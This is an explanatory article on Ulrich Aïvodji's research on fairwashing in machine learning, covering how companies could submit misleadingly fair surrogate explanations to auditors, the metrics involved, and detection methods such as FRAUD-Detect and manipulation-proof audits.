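# Ulrich Aïvodji's research on fairwashing, the privacy risks of explanations and the auditing of machine learning models

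## Who Ulrich Aïvodji is and what his research assumes

Ulrich Aïvodji is a computer scientist at the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS), an engineering school in Montréal, and an associate academic member of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute. He studies fairness, privacy and explanation in machine learning, nearly always with co-authors. In 2019 he and five co-authors introduced the word "fairwashing" to the field for giving people the false impression that a model is fair. He has since measured how far that deception can go and worked on ways to detect it. He has also studied what explanations of a model reveal about the people whose data was used to train it.

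### From ridesharing to machine learning

Aïvodji began with research on privacy. After an engineering diploma in Morocco, he did his doctorate at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, supervised by Marie-José Huguet and Marc-Olivier Killijian, and defended it in January 2018. In his thesis, *Technologies respectueuses de la vie privée pour le covoiturage*, Aïvodji (2018) asked whether a ridesharing service could work while its users kept their origins and destinations private. He designed cryptographic protocols for two of the tasks such a service must perform, which are finding pick-up and drop-off points for a driver and a rider, and matching many drivers with many riders. His experiments indicated that the protection did not degrade the service. Ridesharing users have reason to be wary of the company that runs the service. The thesis mentions a scandal over Uber monitoring riders' locations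 for entertainment. His later work is based on a similar suspicion of companies that run machine learning models.

Aïvodji spent the summer of 2016 in Montréal, partly in Sébastien Gambs's lab at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), and joined Gambs there as a postdoctoral researcher in 2018. The two worked on privacy and ethics in machine learning, in part through an interdisciplinary project with funding from Canada's privacy commissioner. Gambs's *Privacy and ethics* lists the project's results, including a paper on fairwashing and one on using a model's explanations to copy it.

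Aïvodji then moved to ÉTS, where he leads the Trustworthy Information Systems Lab. He was probably promoted from assistant to associate professor between autumn 2025 and August 2026. CASCON's *Ulrich Aıvodji* (2025), a conference biography from that autumn, lists him as an assistant professor, as do his own home page and Mila's *Ulrich Aivodji* page, but a notice that Aïvodji (2026) posted on 17 August 2026 lists him as an associate professor. The notice advertises a postdoctoral position on trustworthy AI assistants for scientific research, which he and Hugo Larochelle of Mila will supervise jointly. Topics include AI-assisted peer review and verifiable mathematical reasoning.

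Aïvodji worked on his three main fairwashing papers during his two Montréal posts, and Gambs co-wrote all three. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea while Aïvodji was at UQAM. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) lists his ÉTS address, but according to a footnote he worked on it at UQAM. He was at ÉTS by 2022, when *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for detecting fairwashing. Most of his co-authors on that paper belonged to the University of Toronto or the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto.

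More recent papers listed on ÉTS's *Ulrich Aïvodji* page are about fairness when people's group membership is not recorded, tabular foundation models, and collective action. Tabular foundation models are pretrained models that make predictions from new tables of data without being trained on each task. In collective action, users coordinate to change how a platform's model behaves.

### Black boxes and surrogates

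Lenders, courts and hospitals use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, who might reoffend and who is ill. Many of these models are black boxes. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, uses the term for a model whose internal parameters outsiders cannot access, for instance because they can reach it only through an online interface. It also uses the term for a model so complex that people cannot follow its reasoning even with full access. A deep neural network can be a black box even to the bank that owns it, and a simple formula can be one to the bank's customers if the bank keeps it secret.

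One remedy is to build a model that people can read, which requires the cooperation of whoever trains and uses it. The other is to keep the black box and explain its decisions after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. The fairwashing papers concentrate on a common form of post-hoc explanation called a surrogate, a second, simpler model that imitates the first. To make one, the company takes a set of people, records the black box's decision on each, and trains a readable model on those decisions as if they were the right answers. The training doesn't take into account whether the decisions were correct or fair.

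The 2019 paper uses rule lists as surrogates. A lender's surrogate with three rules might look like this:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has held the same job for two years, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the loan is smaller than three months' income, approve.

If no rule applies, refuse.

The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. Rule 1 comes first, so an applicant with a missed payment is refused no matter how long they have held their job. The later papers use small decision trees and logistic regressions (formulas that add up weighted features of a person) for the same purpose. A list like this only approximates the lender's black-box model, which the lender goes on using. Readers can easily mistake the list for the lender's actual policy.

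A surrogate can explain the whole black box or just one decision. A surrogate for the whole model, such as a rule list, has to reproduce the black box's decisions across a whole population, while a surrogate for one decision has to match the black box only for the person concerned and people with similar profiles. Two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, produce explanations of this second, local kind. A local explanation could fit one applicant well and be badly wrong about applicants elsewhere in the population. The 2019 paper covers both kinds, while the 2021 and 2022 papers deal with surrogates for the whole model.

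### Fidelity and the parity gap

An auditor who receives a surrogate will want to know how well it imitates the black box. The usual measure is fidelity. For a black box $b$, a surrogate $c$ and a set $X$ of people,

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{I}\big(c(x) = b(x)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the two models give the same decision on person $x$ and 0 if they do not. Fidelity is thus the share of people on whom the models give the same decision. When the surrogate explains a single decision, fidelity is simply 1 or 0.

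For unfairness the papers mainly use the parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If $\hat{y} = 1$ stands for a favourable decision and $s$ for membership of one group or the other (women or men, for example), the gap is

$$\big|P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 1) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 0)\big|.$$

Researchers call a gap of zero demographic parity or statistical parity. For a single decision, Aïvodji and colleagues compute the gap over the people most similar to the applicant, because a rate has to be measured over a group.

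Suppose a bank's black-box model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.40, so the parity gap is 0.20. A surrogate model that makes the same decision for all but 50 of these people has a fidelity of 0.95, whoever the 50 are. If they are 25 men and 25 women whom the bank refused and the surrogate approves, both rates rise by 0.05 and the gap stays at 0.20. If all 50 refused applicants are women, the surrogate's approval rate for women is 0.50 and the gap falls to 0.10. Fairwashing exploits the fact that fidelity measures only the number of disagreements, regardless of whom they affect.

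Other definitions of fairness take account of what people actually did or would have done. Equal opportunity compares the groups' approval rates only among people who deserved approval, such as borrowers who would have repaid. Equalized odds also compares the rates among people who did not deserve approval. The size of the gap depends on the definition. When Aïvodji and colleagues trained an AdaBoost black box, which combines many weak models, on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the gap between women and men was 0.17 by statistical parity and 0.12 by equal opportunity.

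Shamsabadi and colleagues prefer the parity gap for audits because the auditor does not know the true outcomes. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. The auditor could treat the black box's own decisions as the truth, but those are the decisions being audited. To calculate the parity gap, the auditor needs only the decisions and the group labels.

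The parity gap is still a crude measure. Ferry and colleagues point out that a model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by such standards but useless. They also note that non-discrimination law often requires a case-by-case assessment, which no single statistic can provide. A large parity gap is best treated as a reason to investigate further.

### The audit

The fairwashing papers assume the same scenario. A company uses a black box to make decisions about its users. Some users suspect bias and send an auditor their data along with the decisions they received. The auditor then demands, perhaps with legal force, a readable model that explains those decisions. The company trains this model, called a surrogate, and hands it over, and the auditor checks its fidelity and fairness. The company keeps the black box, and can cite trade secrets and intellectual property as reasons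 not to disclose it.

In these papers, the "suing group" is the people who received the decisions that need explaining. In the 2019 paper, they may complain together and expect one explanation that holds for all of them, or one person may complain and receive an explanation of a single decision. The auditor can be an outside body or the users themselves. In every case, the company picks the explanation. An honest company would fit the surrogate only to match the black box, but a company that fears the result has an incentive to look for a surrogate that matches nearly as well and has a smaller parity gap.

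Aïvodji and colleagues envision this situation and do not report a company caught doing it. The nearest real case in Aïvodji's work is the Apple Card, which Ferry and colleagues describe. In 2019 users and journalists raised concerns that the card's algorithm might be giving women much lower credit limits than men with similar or worse finances. The algorithm did not take gender as an input, but a disparity was still possible because other attributes can correlate with gender. Leaving gender out also made any disparity harder to audit. The fairwashing papers allow for such cases. Shamsabadi and colleagues, for instance, do not assume that the black box used the sensitive attribute in training.

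A second simplification is that the suing group in the 2021 experiments is a random 16.5% of each dataset, or about 8,000 people for the census data and about 1,000 for a dataset of criminal offenders in Florida. Real complainants would be mostly people who had been turned down. If everyone in the suing group had been refused, approval rates would be zero for both the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and so would the black box's parity gap, so the measure works only if the suing group also includes people with favourable decisions. The group experiments therefore resemble an audit of a cross-section of customers more than a lawsuit by rejected ones. The single-person experiments of 2019 are closer to a real dispute, since they cover only rejected members of the disadvantaged group.

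The company can choose its explanation because of a gap in the law. Aïvodji and colleagues read the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, as requiring explanations for model decisions that significantly affect people. They find no precise directions in it about what makes an explanation valid, and they call this a "legal loophole". Whether the GDPR requires explanations at all is open to dispute. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, whose legal article Aïvodji and colleagues cite, deny in its title that the regulation contains a right to explanation of automated decisions. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that, without a definition of a valid explanation, a model provider can choose whichever readable model suits its needs.

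The EU's AI Act has since added firmer duties. Ferry and colleagues read Article 13 as requiring transparency for all "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers many applications in practice, and Article 86 as introducing a right to an explanation of individual decisions. These provisions strengthen the case for demanding an explanation, but many different surrogates can fit the same decisions, and a duty to explain does not by itself determine which one a company must provide. The right in Article 86 also applies to one person at a time, like the single complaint in the 2019 paper. Someone who receives an explanation of one refusal cannot compute a parity gap from it, because that requires decisions about many people and someone with a reason to collect them.

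## Fairwashing: how an explanation can make an unfair model look fair

The auditor judges a surrogate by its fidelity and its parity gap, but the company decides which surrogate to submit. In their 2019 paper, Aïvodji and colleagues defined fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". That definition could cover values other than fairness, but all their experiments are about fairness between groups.

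They used "rationalization" to mean finding a readable surrogate that approximates the black box and is fairer than it by some chosen measure. Model rationalization covers the decisions on a whole group, and outcome rationalization covers a single decision. Rationalization leads to fairwashing when the surrogate has high fidelity and is significantly less unfair than the black box. The paper sets no general threshold for either condition, though in the group experiment they looked for a parity gap at most half as large as the black box's.

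### Honest errors and other uses of the word

A surrogate can have a smaller parity gap than the black box without anyone intending it. Shamsabadi and colleagues define the fairwashing violation as the black box's gap minus the surrogate's, and they distinguish deliberate violations from involuntary ones, which are side effects of imperfect fidelity. A positive violation therefore does not prove deceit, since an honest company can also produce a high-fidelity surrogate with a smaller gap.

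Explanations can also be less accurate for one group when no one is trying to deceive. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested four popular explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, and found that fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%.

Later authors have used "fairwashing" for other deceptions. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, apply it to a platform that answers an auditor's queries from a compliant stand-in model while its users get decisions from a discriminatory one. This platform falsifies the decisions the auditor sees, whereas in the scenario of Aïvodji and colleagues, users bring the auditor real decisions and only the explanation misleads. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues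 (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, use the word for models built so that tools like LIME and SHAP fail to reveal their use of a protected attribute. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) uses it for shifts in the test data that make a model look fairer.

### How ten decisions can halve the gap

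Suppose a lender's black box approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a parity gap of 0.20. The lender submits a surrogate that disagrees with the black box about ten people. It refuses five men whom the black box approved and approves five women whom the black box refused. The surrogate matches the black box on 190 of 200 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%, but its gap is only 0.10. Other surrogates with ten disagreements would give the auditor a different impression:

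| Model | Men approved | Women approved | Parity gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | – |
| Surrogate that refuses 5 approved men and approves 5 refused women | 55 | 45 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Surrogate that refuses 2 approved people and approves 3 refused people in each group | 61 | 41 | 0.20 | 95% |
| Surrogate that approves 5 refused men and refuses 5 approved women | 65 | 35 | 0.30 | 95% |

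Balagopalan and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the pattern. Score an applicant +1 if only the surrogate approves them, −1 if only the black box does, and 0 if the two models agree. Let $\bar r$ be a group's average score. Then, with each gap written as the men's approval rate minus the women's,

$$\text{gap}(c) = \text{gap}(b) + \bar r_{\text{men}} - \bar r_{\text{women}}.$$

For the lender's surrogate, the averages are −0.05 for men and +0.05 for women, so the gap is 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.10. When the groups are the same size, a surrogate with fidelity $f$ can therefore change the gap by up to $2(1-f)$, which is 0.10 at 95% fidelity.

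When one group is smaller, a surrogate can close the gap by changing fewer decisions. Suppose the 200 applicants were 150 men and 50 women, and the black box approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women, as before. A surrogate that approved ten of the refused women would raise the women's rate to 60% and remove the gap, and its fidelity would still be 95%.

In practice a company cannot pick these ten people one by one, because the surrogate has to be a short list of rules, a small tree or a formula, and a rule applies to everyone who fits it. A rule that accepts more of the refused women will usually accept some men as well. The data determine whether any readable model makes the errors the company needs.

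### The Rashomon set

Such models often exist because many models of one type can match a black box almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this kind of multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of one type that perform almost as well as a reference model. In their 2021 paper, Aïvodji and colleagues define it for a model type $\mathcal{F}$, a reference surrogate $c^*$ and a tolerance $\tau$ as

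$$R = \{\, c \in \mathcal{F} : L(c) \le (1+\tau)\,L(c^*) \,\},$$

where $L$ measures how badly a surrogate matches the black box. If $L$ is simply the share of disagreements, the reference surrogate disagrees on 5% of people and $\tau$ is 0.2, then the set contains every surrogate of that type that disagrees on at most 6%.

Models in the set can differ greatly from one another. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that a model in the set can disagree with the best one on a share of cases up to twice the best model's error, plus the tolerance. For example, the first and last surrogates in the table above each disagree with the black box about ten people, but they disagree with each other about twenty.

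Aïvodji and colleagues measure the risk of fairwashing by the lowest unfairness in the Rashomon set. A dishonest company can submit a surrogate from the set if its gap is close to zero, but fairwashing fails if every surrogate has about the same gap as the black box. In their tests with logistic regressions explaining a neural network, the range of gaps was wider on the census data than on the Florida offender data, so the census model was easier to fairwash.

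They computed the ranges with a method from *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021). Coston and colleagues wanted to help lenders and regulators check whether a fairer model could replace the current one without losing performance. If such a model exists, the lender can hardly defend its current model as a business necessity. A company that fairwashes makes a similar search, but it shows the fairer model to the auditor and keeps using the old one.

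The 2021 estimates of risk may be too low. Langlade and colleagues say that methods like Coston and colleagues' tend to underestimate the range of fairness in a Rashomon set, because they replace the actual error rate with an approximation that is easier to optimize. Their own method uses the actual error rate. On data about Taiwanese credit card users, they looked at small decision diagrams (trees whose branches can merge) that were nearly as accurate as the best one. These ranged from a diagram that predicted default 28 percentage points more often for women than for men to one that predicted it 19 points more often for men. However, these models predicted real outcomes instead of imitating a black box, and the gaps were measured on the 500 people used for training, where they can vary more than they would on new people.

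They also found that the range narrows as models get simpler. At the same accuracy tolerance, the range for scoring systems, which add up points for a person's attributes, was −0.215 to 0.120 with up to 15 non-zero coefficients and −0.124 to −0.009 with up to nine. An auditor who insisted on a very simple surrogate might therefore leave a dishonest company a narrower range to choose from, though simpler surrogates would probably match the black box less well.

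An honest company may be unlikely to submit the fairest surrogate by accident, even when the range is wide. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) studied sets of equally accurate models and concluded that it is important to look for the fair ones deliberately instead of choosing arbitrarily. If the same holds for surrogates, one at the fairest edge of the set is more likely to be the result of a search.

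### The 2019 experiment

Aïvodji and colleagues first tested the idea on two datasets with well-known biases. Adult Income uses 1994 US census data and records whether each of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000. ProPublica Recidivism covers 6,167 offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. They compared women with men in the first dataset and Black people with white people in the second. Their black boxes were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

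LaundryML, an algorithm by Aïvodji and his coauthors, searches for short rule lists that agree closely with the black box and have a small parity gap. It produced 600 candidates per dataset. The researchers then chose the candidate with the highest fidelity among those whose gap was at most half the black box's.

| Dataset | Black box's gap | Surrogate's gap | Surrogate's fidelity | Importance rank of the sensitive attribute |
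|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 | from 2nd to last |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 | from 5th to 13th |

The ranks come from FairML, a tool that estimates how much each attribute matters to a model's decisions. The sensitive attribute was gender for the census data and race for the offender data. An auditor who ran FairML only on the surrogate would think gender hardly mattered, although it was the second most important attribute in the model that made the decisions.

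The census result is much stronger than the other one, where fidelity was 0.748. At that level, the surrogate disagrees with the black box on about one decision in four, and an auditor with even a modest standard could reject it. On both datasets, fidelity fell as LaundryML put more weight on fairness. The experiment therefore shows that a convincing fairwashed surrogate can exist, but not that one exists for every black box.

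Aïvodji and his colleagues also simulated complaints by individuals. They took 2,634 women from the census data and 285 Black people from the offender data who had received unfavourable decisions and whose local parity gap was above 0.05. They measured this gap among the 10% of the suing group most similar to the person. For each person, LaundryML searched for the rule list with the smallest local gap that gave the same decision as the black box. It found a matching list for between 92.9% and 100% of the women, depending on the weight given to fairness, and for all of the Black people. At the highest weight, every woman could receive an explanation with a local gap of zero. For the Black people, the gap was at most half the black box's.

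These success rates are less impressive than they look, because the rule list had to match only one decision. A list that refused everyone in the neighbourhood would match the woman's refusal and have a gap of zero, but she would learn almost nothing about the black box from it.

### The 2021 study

The first paper left open whether a fairwashed surrogate would also work for people outside the group it was made for. In preliminary tests, fidelity was slightly lower for people outside the suing group, which suggested that an auditor might catch a company by including more people. In 2021 Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with four datasets and four types of black box: AdaBoost, deep neural networks, random forests and XgBoost. Besides the parity gap, they measured equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality, which compares approval rates among people who did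 not deserve approval. They used logistic regressions, rule lists and decision trees as surrogates and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

With unfairness cut at least in half, the logistic regressions still had high fidelity:

| Dataset | People | Groups compared | Black boxes' parity gap | Surrogates' fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | women and men | 0.16–0.17 | above 92% |
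| Bank Marketing | 41,175 | ages 30–60 and all others | 0.09–0.10 | above 96% |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | African-American and Caucasian | 0.24–0.28 | above 81% |
| Default Credit | 29,986 | women and men | 0.02–0.03 | above 90% |

The Bank Marketing task is to predict which customers of a Portuguese bank will sign up for a term deposit, and the Default Credit task is to predict which credit card users in Taiwan will fail to pay. COMPAS is another version of the Florida offender data.

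Aïvodji and his colleagues also trained surrogates with no limit on unfairness, in effect honest ones, and found that the fairwashed surrogates had only slightly lower fidelity. This comparison matters more than the raw percentages, because a fidelity of 81% looks suspicious on its own but much less so if an honest logistic regression does little better.

Of the four datasets, Adult Income provides the best evidence for the authors' case, because the gap was substantial and the surrogate could halve it while keeping fidelity above 92%. The Default Credit models showed little unfairness to begin with, and a gap of 0.03 would hardly worry an auditor even before it was halved. The COMPAS models were the most unfair, but their surrogates had the lowest fidelity.

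The authors also tested the surrogates on other people, using a separate 16.5% of each dataset that they had not used to build either model. Fidelity and unfairness were similar to those in the suing group. Some surrogates did noticeably worse on the new people, but the authors concluded that an auditor who relied on a drop in fidelity would miss most of them. A company could therefore use the same explanation to justify later decisions. But the new people were a random sample from the same dataset, so the test does not cover complainants from another region or a later year.

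Companies also replace their models, and an old explanation might not fit the new one. Aïvodji and his colleagues built surrogates for one black box and measured their fidelity to the three others. On Adult Income, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 94% fidelity to AdaBoost, 95% to the random forest and 93% to XgBoost. Fidelity stayed high in many of their tests, though some surrogates did not transfer to other models.

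That example is weaker than it first appears. The surrogate's unfairness, measured by predictive equality, was limited to 0.05, but the neural network's was only 0.06, so there was little unfairness to hide. The four black boxes were also trained for the same task on the same data, and such models tend to make similar decisions. An update that changed the training data or the lending policy would be a harder test.

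All the tasks in both papers are yes-or-no decisions about people described in a table, with two groups to compare. The authors say that fairwashing of continuous outputs, such as predicted probabilities, remains an open problem. The results do not show how easily a company could fairwash a model that reads free text or images.

### Fidelity and trust

Neither paper tested whether a fairwashed surrogate would persuade a person. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested a related deception on experts in law and criminal justice. They built a bail model that used race and gender, and an explanation that left both out and mentioned factors the experts considered relevant, such as previous jail time. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw this explanation than if they saw the model itself.

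Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can mislead in this way with perfect fidelity, because other attributes can stand in for race or gender. The surrogate then makes exactly the same decisions as the black box, so their parity gaps are identical, but the reasons in the explanation can still be false. A fairwashed surrogate of the kind Aïvodji and colleagues studied has to differ from the black box on some decisions, and an auditor can look for those differences.

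Aïvodji and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity has several critics. They defend using it because it is still the popular measure of quality for explanations of whole models, and so a reasonable choice for raising awareness of the risk. The defence is sound for that purpose, since it is useful for auditors who rely on fidelity to know that a surrogate can score well on it and still hide half of a model's unfairness. But the 2021 results do not show that fairwashing would go undetected by a different measure. Aïvodji and colleagues themselves suggested that a fairwashed surrogate's fidelity might be low in particular subgroups, and FRAUD-Detect, the 2022 detector, compares the surrogate's errors in one group with its errors in the other.

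## Whether an auditor can detect fairwashing

In the 200-applicant example, the fairwashed surrogate refuses five men whom the lender's black box approves, and approves five women whom the black box refuses. An honest surrogate could also disagree with the black box about ten people, but its errors would probably fall more evenly. FRAUD-Detect tests for this difference. Shamsabadi and colleagues based it on a theorem about how far a surrogate's parity gap shrinks when its errors are equally common in both groups.

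### Why honest errors shrink the gap

The theorem uses the black box's decisions as the reference, whether or not they were right. The surrogate's true-positive rate $T$ is the share of the black box's approvals that the surrogate repeats. Its false-positive rate $F$ is the share of the black box's refusals that the surrogate turns into approvals. If the black box approves a share $p$ of a group, the surrogate approves

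$$pT + (1-p)F = F + p(T-F).$$

Suppose $T$ and $F$ are the same for men and women. Subtracting the women's approval rate from the men's removes the $F$ at the front, which leaves

$$\text{gap}(c) = \text{gap}(b)\,(T-F), \qquad \text{violation} = \text{gap}(b)\,(1+F-T).$$

Unless the surrogate copies the black box perfectly ($T=1$ and $F=0$), its gap is smaller than the black box's, because evenly spread errors reduce the difference between the groups.

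An honest surrogate with a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 in both groups approves 57 of the 60 men whom the black box approved and 2 of the 40 whom it refused, for a total of 59. It approves 38 of the 40 approved women and 3 of the 60 refused women, for a total of 41. Its fidelity is 95% and the gap between its approval rates for men and women is 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the black box, so the lender has understated the gap by 0.02 without trying to.

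Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the black box is unfair. They assume that the surrogate's fidelity is imperfect and that no company would submit a surrogate that looks less fair than its black box. The conclusion is too strong even under these assumptions, because the formula covers only surrogates whose error rates are the same for both groups. The second surrogate in the earlier table had a fidelity of 95% and exactly the same gap as the black box. Its true-positive rates were 0.967 for men and 0.95 for women, and its false-positive rates were 0.075 and 0.05. An imperfect surrogate can therefore reproduce the black box's gap, but only if its error rates differ between the groups.

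The formula is more useful for showing how much of a gap evenly spread errors can hide. Among the 200 applicants, a surrogate with equal error rates and 95% fidelity always has a gap of 0.18. To halve the black box's gap, the surrogate's fidelity would have to fall to 75%. To close it, the surrogate would have to approve people the black box refused as often as people it approved. A company that wants both high fidelity and a much smaller gap therefore needs a surrogate that makes different errors for men and women, and an auditor can look for that pattern.

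### How FRAUD-Detect works

The two surrogates have the same fidelity, but their error rates are easy to tell apart:

| Surrogate | True-positive rate, men | True-positive rate, women | False-positive rate, men | False-positive rate, women | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Fairwashed | 0.917 | 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.10 |

FRAUD-Detect reduces this comparison to one number:

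1. The auditor takes the suing group's profiles, group labels and decisions, and runs the surrogate on the same people.
2. For each group, the auditor calculates the true-positive and false-positive rates, along with the false-negative rate ($1-T$) and the true-negative rate ($1-F$).
3. The auditor measures how far apart the two groups' lists of rates are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the $i$-th rates for the two groups, the divergence is $\sum_i r_i \log(r_i/s_i)$. It is zero when the lists match.
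4. If the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

The auditor needs no access to the black box beyond the decisions that users have already received.

The divergence is zero for the honest surrogate in the example and infinite for the fairwashed one. The fairwashed surrogate never refuses a woman the black box approved or approves a man the black box refused, so the formula divides by zero. Shamsabadi and colleagues had the same problem in some of their tests with heavy fairwashing. In a small group, an honest surrogate could also make no errors of one kind by chance, so an auditor who gets an infinite result should check the rates themselves.

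### Setting the threshold

The tests used the COMPAS, Adult Income and Bank Marketing datasets, the same four types of black box as the 2021 study, and logistic regressions and decision trees as surrogates. The divergence generally rose as the researchers forced the surrogate's gap down. On COMPAS, halving the gap of decision trees that explained a random forest quadrupled the divergence.

An auditor also needs to know how often the method would wrongly flag an honest company. The paper's supplement lists average divergences for "5%" and "50%" fairwashing, presumably reductions of that size in the gap, but no false-alarm rates. The ranges below cover all eight pairings of black box and surrogate.

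| Dataset | Average divergence, 5% fairwashing | Average divergence, 50% fairwashing |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.101–0.170 | 0.164–0.261 |
| Adult Income | 0.128–0.154 | 0.148–0.213 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.033–0.053 | 0.034–0.059 |

No single threshold works for all three. A threshold of 0.1 would flag the average COMPAS surrogate with only slight fairwashing and miss the average Bank Marketing surrogate with heavy fairwashing. On Bank Marketing, the averages for slight and heavy fairwashing are almost the same. Results also varied a lot between random splits of the data. For example, one COMPAS average of 0.261 had a spread of 0.124 either way.

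Shamsabadi and colleagues recommend a threshold just above the level that unavoidable error would produce. They derive a lower bound for it, which risks more false accusations, and an upper bound, which misses more fairwashing. As a practical alternative, the auditor could use data it already has to train some honest surrogates on the suing group's decisions and see what divergences they produce.

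The threshold matters even more if the company knows about the detector. The researchers looked for the fairest high-fidelity surrogates that stayed below various thresholds. For a COMPAS black box with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 still allowed a surrogate with no gap. A threshold of 0.1 kept the gap at 0.107 or more, which still lets the company hide half the original gap. For the same type of black box, the average surrogate with only 5% fairwashing already scores slightly above 0.1. On Adult Income, the search did not reliably find the smallest possible gap, so the detector may be easier to evade there than the results suggest.

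In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues attribute this weakness to what the company knows. FRAUD-Detect compares the surrogate with the company's own decisions, so the company can run the same check before the auditor does.

### Comparing the gaps directly

The auditor could catch the lender in the example more simply. The auditor has the 200 decisions and knows who is a man and who is a woman, so they can calculate the black box's gap of 0.20 and compare it with the surrogate's 0.10. FRAUD-Detect needs the same data, so it works only where this comparison would also work.

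Shamsabadi and colleagues reject the comparison as proof of intent because honest surrogates can also have smaller gaps, and usually did in their experiments.

A high divergence does not prove intent, because Balagopalan and colleagues found fidelity differences between groups even in explanations that nobody had manipulated. FRAUD-Detect adds information about the source of the discrepancy. By the theorem's full formula, which allows for unequal error rates, 0.083 of the fairwashed surrogate's 0.10 violation comes from treating men and women differently, and the other 0.017 comes from evenly spread errors.

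An auditor who wants to know whether the lender approves fewer women should calculate the gap directly from the black box's decisions. FRAUD-Detect is useful afterwards if a regulator also wants to know whether the lender gave a misleading explanation. A high divergence would be a good reason to ask how the lender built its surrogate and which alternatives it rejected.

Laberge, Aïvodji and co-authors found in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) that SHAP's feature scores, another kind of explanation, can also mislead a fairness audit.

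### When the company falsifies its answers

Both the direct comparison and FRAUD-Detect assume that the auditor has the decisions users actually received. But auditors often have to query the company's system themselves, and a company that recognises their queries can answer them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case, reported by Reuters in 2025. According to that report, Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, and repeatedly ran the same searches to delete the advertisements before the regulators saw them.

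The main proposals for resisting such falsification give the auditor either a source of information that the company does not control or a way to hide which answers matter. Aïvodji is not an author of these proposals, though Gambs and Julien Ferry, another frequent co-author, worked on one.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who relies only on the company's audit interface cannot detect falsified answers that meet the fairness standard. They propose comparing those answers with what ordinary users see. The two sources rarely match perfectly. For example, a hiring platform's audit interface might record gender while its public site shows only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from first names. Wrong guesses create some mismatches even if the company is honest, so the auditor raises an alarm only when there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain.

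They tested this on census data with first names added to the profiles. The name-based guess was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting falsification just large enough to make the model look fair, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest company. The auditor must measure the accuracy of the guesses from outside sources, such as a census, because a company that supplied the figure could make its own falsifications look like ordinary error. The method also fails if the company can recognise the auditor on its public site.

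In the 2025 paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the auditor prior knowledge in the form of a set of cases with known correct answers. If the company's answers are wrong more often than a good model's would be, the auditor suspects falsification. The cases must stay private, because a company that knew them could always find answers that looked both fair and accurate. The auditor can base the threshold for suspicion on the error rate of the best available models.

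This method worked well only when the task was easy. The researchers simulated audits with up to 5,000 queries on US employment data and on photographs of celebrities. When the model had to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, the unfairness a company could hide fell to zero as the audit grew. In the other tests shown, some unfairness stayed hidden however many queries the auditor sent. Even good models make many errors on hard tasks, and falsified answers are difficult to distinguish from those errors. The method is also harder to apply to lending, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

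Godinot and colleagues have the company answer a large set of cases, of which the auditor uses only some. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval lets the auditor collect the chosen answers without the company learning which they are, so the company can't alter only those. The auditor also includes some check queries whose true answers it already knows from elsewhere, and catches the company if it has altered any of those answers.

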